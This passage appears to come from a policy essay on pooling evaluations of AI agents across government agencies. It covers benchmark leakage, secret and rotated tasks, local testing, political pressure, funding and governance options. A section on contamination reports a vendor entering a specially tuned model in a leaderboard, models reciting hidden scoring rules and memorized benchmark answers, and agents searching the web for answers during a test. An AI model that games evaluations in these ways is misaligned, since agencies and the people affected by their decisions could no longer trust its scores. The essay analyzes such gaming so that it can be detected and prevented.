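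The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the scoring. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that an attacker who searches a fixed list of harms will never find one that the list omits. Gaikwad found harmful behavior that English benchmarks had missed by prompting an openly available model in other languages. The paper recommends including evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers'. For a benefits suite, these could include a rural office, or an advice center that handles claims that went wrong.

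Even the design of the mock workplace affects the ranking. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested the same agents in a full simulated company and in smaller environments that experts had built around each task. The agents scored higher in the smaller environments, and the best agent changed in three of the eight tasks, though each comparison rests on few runs. If one team builds the claims database for all agencies, its choices could decide which product wins at every agency.

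One advantage of a common suite is that repairing a faulty test once corrects it for everybody. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after repairs to Terminal-Bench, a public set of tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, the average pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80%. On another task, it fell from 53% to 37% because the old scoring program had accepted wrong answers.

### When the agent has seen the answers

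The more agencies use a suite, the more a vendor gains from doing well on it. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation took second place on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The version Meta had released to the public later ranked far lower. An agency that pools results should therefore test the product on sale, not a copy the vendor prepared for the test.

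Vendors may also train on the answers without meaning to, since developers collect training data from the public web. In its audit, OpenAI probed frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends that developers put more effort into privately written tests.

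More specific evidence had appeared by November 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions for writing a piece of choral music. The model gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden scoring program checked, although the task mentioned none. While solving 63 tasks, it stated such hidden rules on nine, and its predecessor did so on one. An AI judge made these counts, so they are approximate. The paper also cites an audit in which the Kimi model kept following a hidden rule after testers edited the task to contradict it. A benefits agent trained on a leaked suite might likewise keep applying last year's rent limit.

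Scores also fell when researchers made small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks, from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some of the changed tasks may have been harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

Leaks can reverse a ranking. The same paper tested four base models, which developers train further to make finished products. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems in one programming benchmark and their reference solutions. Its average across 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four, at 85.2%, but fell to the lowest, at 68.6%, when the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway, but the other three models lost only 1.3 to 5 points.

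An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between searches that turn up only a benchmark's name or question numbers, a question's text or source, and the answer. Testers can catch this by reading the logs, or prevent it by blocking web access if the agent doesn't need it for its work.

### Secret tasks, rotation and local tests

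The obvious remedy is to keep the tasks secret, as NIST does when it runs models on unseen data in a closed environment. Secrecy is harder to maintain when the agent runs on the vendor's own servers, because the vendor receives each task as soon as someone runs it. The contract should forbid the vendor from keeping these tasks or training on them, though an agency may not be able to verify compliance. Secrecy also excludes independent readers who might notice a faulty task, so an outside reviewer should see the full suite under a promise of confidentiality.

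Agencies can also replace some of the tasks regularly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked three frontier models to fill in missing parts of test questions that they should not have been able to work out. The models succeeded much less often with newly generated questions than with those from existing benchmarks.

Rotation can also expose a leak. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the tasks it hasn't seen, but it has seen half of the old ones and passes all of those. In a test with 200 old tasks and 200 new ones, it would fail about 10 of the old and 20 of the new. That gap is barely large enough to rule out chance, so the testers should investigate before they accuse anyone. They also need to keep some old tasks in each edition, or they can't tell whether a product has improved or the test has become easier.

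Benefits offices can easily make new tasks by changing the rules in old ones. If a mock district's rent limit rises from $900 to $940, every correct answer that depends on the limit changes. An agent that has memorized the old answers will fail, while one that reads the rules should do as well as before. Changing the rules would not test agents on types of claims that the suite had never included.

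Locally added tests can do that, especially if each office writes its tasks before it sees the others'. Two such tests also make it possible to estimate how many faults both missed, which one shared test would not, by a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the Pensions Office finds 12 faults in the product and the Housing Office finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The Housing Office has found half of the faults that the Pensions Office found, so its 10 are probably about half of all the faults, and the total is about 20. The two offices have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. If both offices tend to find the same easy faults, the overlap is too large and the true number of missed faults is higher than this estimate.

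These remedies take staff time, and local tests take the most. A reasonable compromise is to keep the common core small and secret, with new tasks each year, and to put more of the effort into tasks each office writes for itself.

### Political use of a shared test

A shared test also gives officials a single place to apply pressure. An official who wants to exclude a vendor might only need to change one scoring rule, rather than influence separate decisions at, say, five agencies.

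US civil-liberties groups have raised this concern about the right in GSA's clause to test for "unsolicited ideological content". McSherry, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, accepts that the government should test for bias, but told FedScoop that the phrase could become code for rejecting a company over content officials have labeled ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, said the clause still gives an official some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", though less than earlier drafts did.

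An executive order limits GSA's freedom here by requiring agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The groups' objection doesn't apply to most of a benefits test, because ideology doesn't affect whether a payment exceeds the legal limit. Agencies can keep judgments about political content out of the common core and publish them separately, with the prompts and full answers. They can also publicly log each change to the scoring rules, who asked for it, and whether the results were already known. A minister could still reject a product for political reasons, but would find it harder to present the decision as a test failure.

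### Small vendors and unearned confidence

A test that costs a vendor $50,000 adds 2.5% to a $2 million order and 25% to one worth $200,000. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes concerns in a report on AI accountability that required evaluations would burden smaller businesses most. Some commenters suggested sharing the cost of developing standards. If agencies pay for the common suite, one test can open several markets to a small company. However, a suite written around a large vendor's general-purpose agent may give no credit to a small company's product that handles only rent support, even if it does that very well.

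Agencies may also treat a pass as a reason to stop checking. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how this can happen. An evaluator agrees to examine only a few risks and reports a good result, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter standards for them. She was criticizing a voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). She objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit.

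*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) cites an earlier requirement, New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Misplaced confidence in a test result can cancel out the benefit of a better agent. Suppose the Housing Office's agent makes mistakes on 500 of 10,000 claims, and caseworkers who check its decisions catch 60% of them, so 200 mistakes reach tenants. The office then uses shared results to choose an agent that makes only 300 mistakes. If it stops the checks because the new agent passed, all 300 reach tenants. Shared results should always include what the test left out, and the office should decide on human checks separately.

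### Who has the staff to test

Staff shortages make it tempting to drop those checks. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges and strong risk management. An official at the Library of Congress said the library often receives more proposals for AI experiments than it can support.

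These are remarks by individual officials, and there appear to be no published figures on how many people in US agencies can test an agent. But the remarks fit what officials at five agencies told GAO about their limited access to specialists. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, an undated memo by a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the Defense Department has a related gap: it lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. The memo proposes a central collection of benchmarks and an extra $10 million for testing and research.

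Pooling eases this shortage, but the agencies with the fewest testers are still the least able to write local tests, which are the main protection against shared blind spots. A pool should therefore lend testers to small agencies as well as give them a suite.

### Why no agency pays for the test that all of them need

Suppose a good test costs $200,000 and is worth $60,000 to each of ten agencies. An agency that paid for it alone would lose $140,000, so none will. Yet the test is worth $600,000 to the ten together, three times its cost. If they split the bill equally, each pays $20,000 and gains $40,000 overall.

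Four agencies could fund the test at $50,000 each, but each would have a net gain of only $10,000, while the other six would gain $60,000 without paying. Every agency therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay. If one of the four drops out, the remaining three would have to pay about $66,700 each, which is more than the test is worth to them, so the plan would fail.

A small charge on purchases would work better than withholding results from agencies that don't pay. Withholding them would exclude the small offices that need them most, and it would be dangerous for urgent warnings, which should always be free. If agencies spend $40 million a year on agents, a 0.5% charge would raise the $200,000, and the agencies that buy the most would pay the most. GSA already funds its main contracting program with a 0.75% fee on sales, although it might need new authority to use such a fee for testing.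 The fee would have to continue for as long as agencies use the suite, since vendors keep updating their products.

Money from vendors is easier to find but can compromise the tester. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack, so they may have shared some of its blind spots. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independently managed common fund with rules on who qualifies as an assessor, so no company would pay its own assessor directly.

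### Four ways to run the pool

A central purchasing agency such as GSA could start soonest. It has contracts that give it the right to test, contact with the agencies that use each product, and a way to collect a fee. But it also promotes the products it has negotiated, so publishing a bad result would embarrass it. A foreign government would have reason to wonder whether the agency had softened the result.

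AI safety institutes know more about testing and sell nothing. Institutes in several countries have already run tests together, which gives them a head start in earning trust abroad. But they know less about benefits work, and much of their access to unreleased models depends on developers' goodwill. Political control can also weaken an institute, as the doubts about CAISSI's independence show.

The third option is an independent clearinghouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal one that would accredit private auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Fees from companies that opt in would finance the system. The government would oversee the auditors directly, and developers would no longer choose the firms that examine them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire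 Their Own Referees* describes the same conflict of interest but proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments.

The clearinghouse proposal covers audits of developers, and none of its four recommendations creates a store of agencies' results. To serve the three benefits offices, it would need auditors who understand benefits and a duty to share findings. Participation is also voluntary, so a vendor with a poor product can stay out, but agencies could prevent this by making participation a condition of purchase. Setting up such a body takes time. SB 813, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2026, gives the state until January 2028 just to certify organizations that can test frontier models.

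An agreement among countries would protect best against pressure from any one government. It could follow the scheme for chemical safety data, in which governments accept each other's data but make their own decisions. Members would have to agree on tasks, languages and inspections, and each would need contracts that let it share results. Such an agreement would be slow to respond to a product that changes every few months, so it would suit setting common methods and inspecting testers better than making urgent decisions about a particular version.

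The ratings below are judgments based on these arguments, since nobody has yet run all four kinds of pool for procured agents.

| Who runs the pool | Independence | Access | Cost | Trust abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central purchasing agency | Weak, because it promotes what it buys | Strong, through its contracts | Lowest, since the contracts and fees exist | Low |
| AI safety institute | Good toward vendors, less certain toward its government | Strong for models, weak for benefits systems | Moderate, mainly for more staff | Fairly high among institutes that test together |
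| Independent clearinghouse | Potentially the best within one country | Good only if contracts require vendors to take part | High, for a new body and its auditors | Moderate, and higher if foreign experts may inspect it |
| Agreement among countries | Best against pressure from one government | Depends on each member's contracts | High to set up, then shared | Highest |

The purchasing agency is the best place to start, because a pool can't test anything without access or money. But the agency should not choose the tester for each product or be able to block a bad result. It can adopt part of the clearinghouse plan without waiting for Congress by keeping a list of qualified testers and picking one at random for each test.

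The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside AI companies, but its terms could also apply to such a list. It says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine, and no payment should depend on what they find. It also calls for several evaluating organizations with different viewpoints, and for openness about where their conclusions differ. For a product that many agencies will use, the purchasing agency could draw two testers from the list, have them write their tasks separately, and publish both sets of results even when they disagree.
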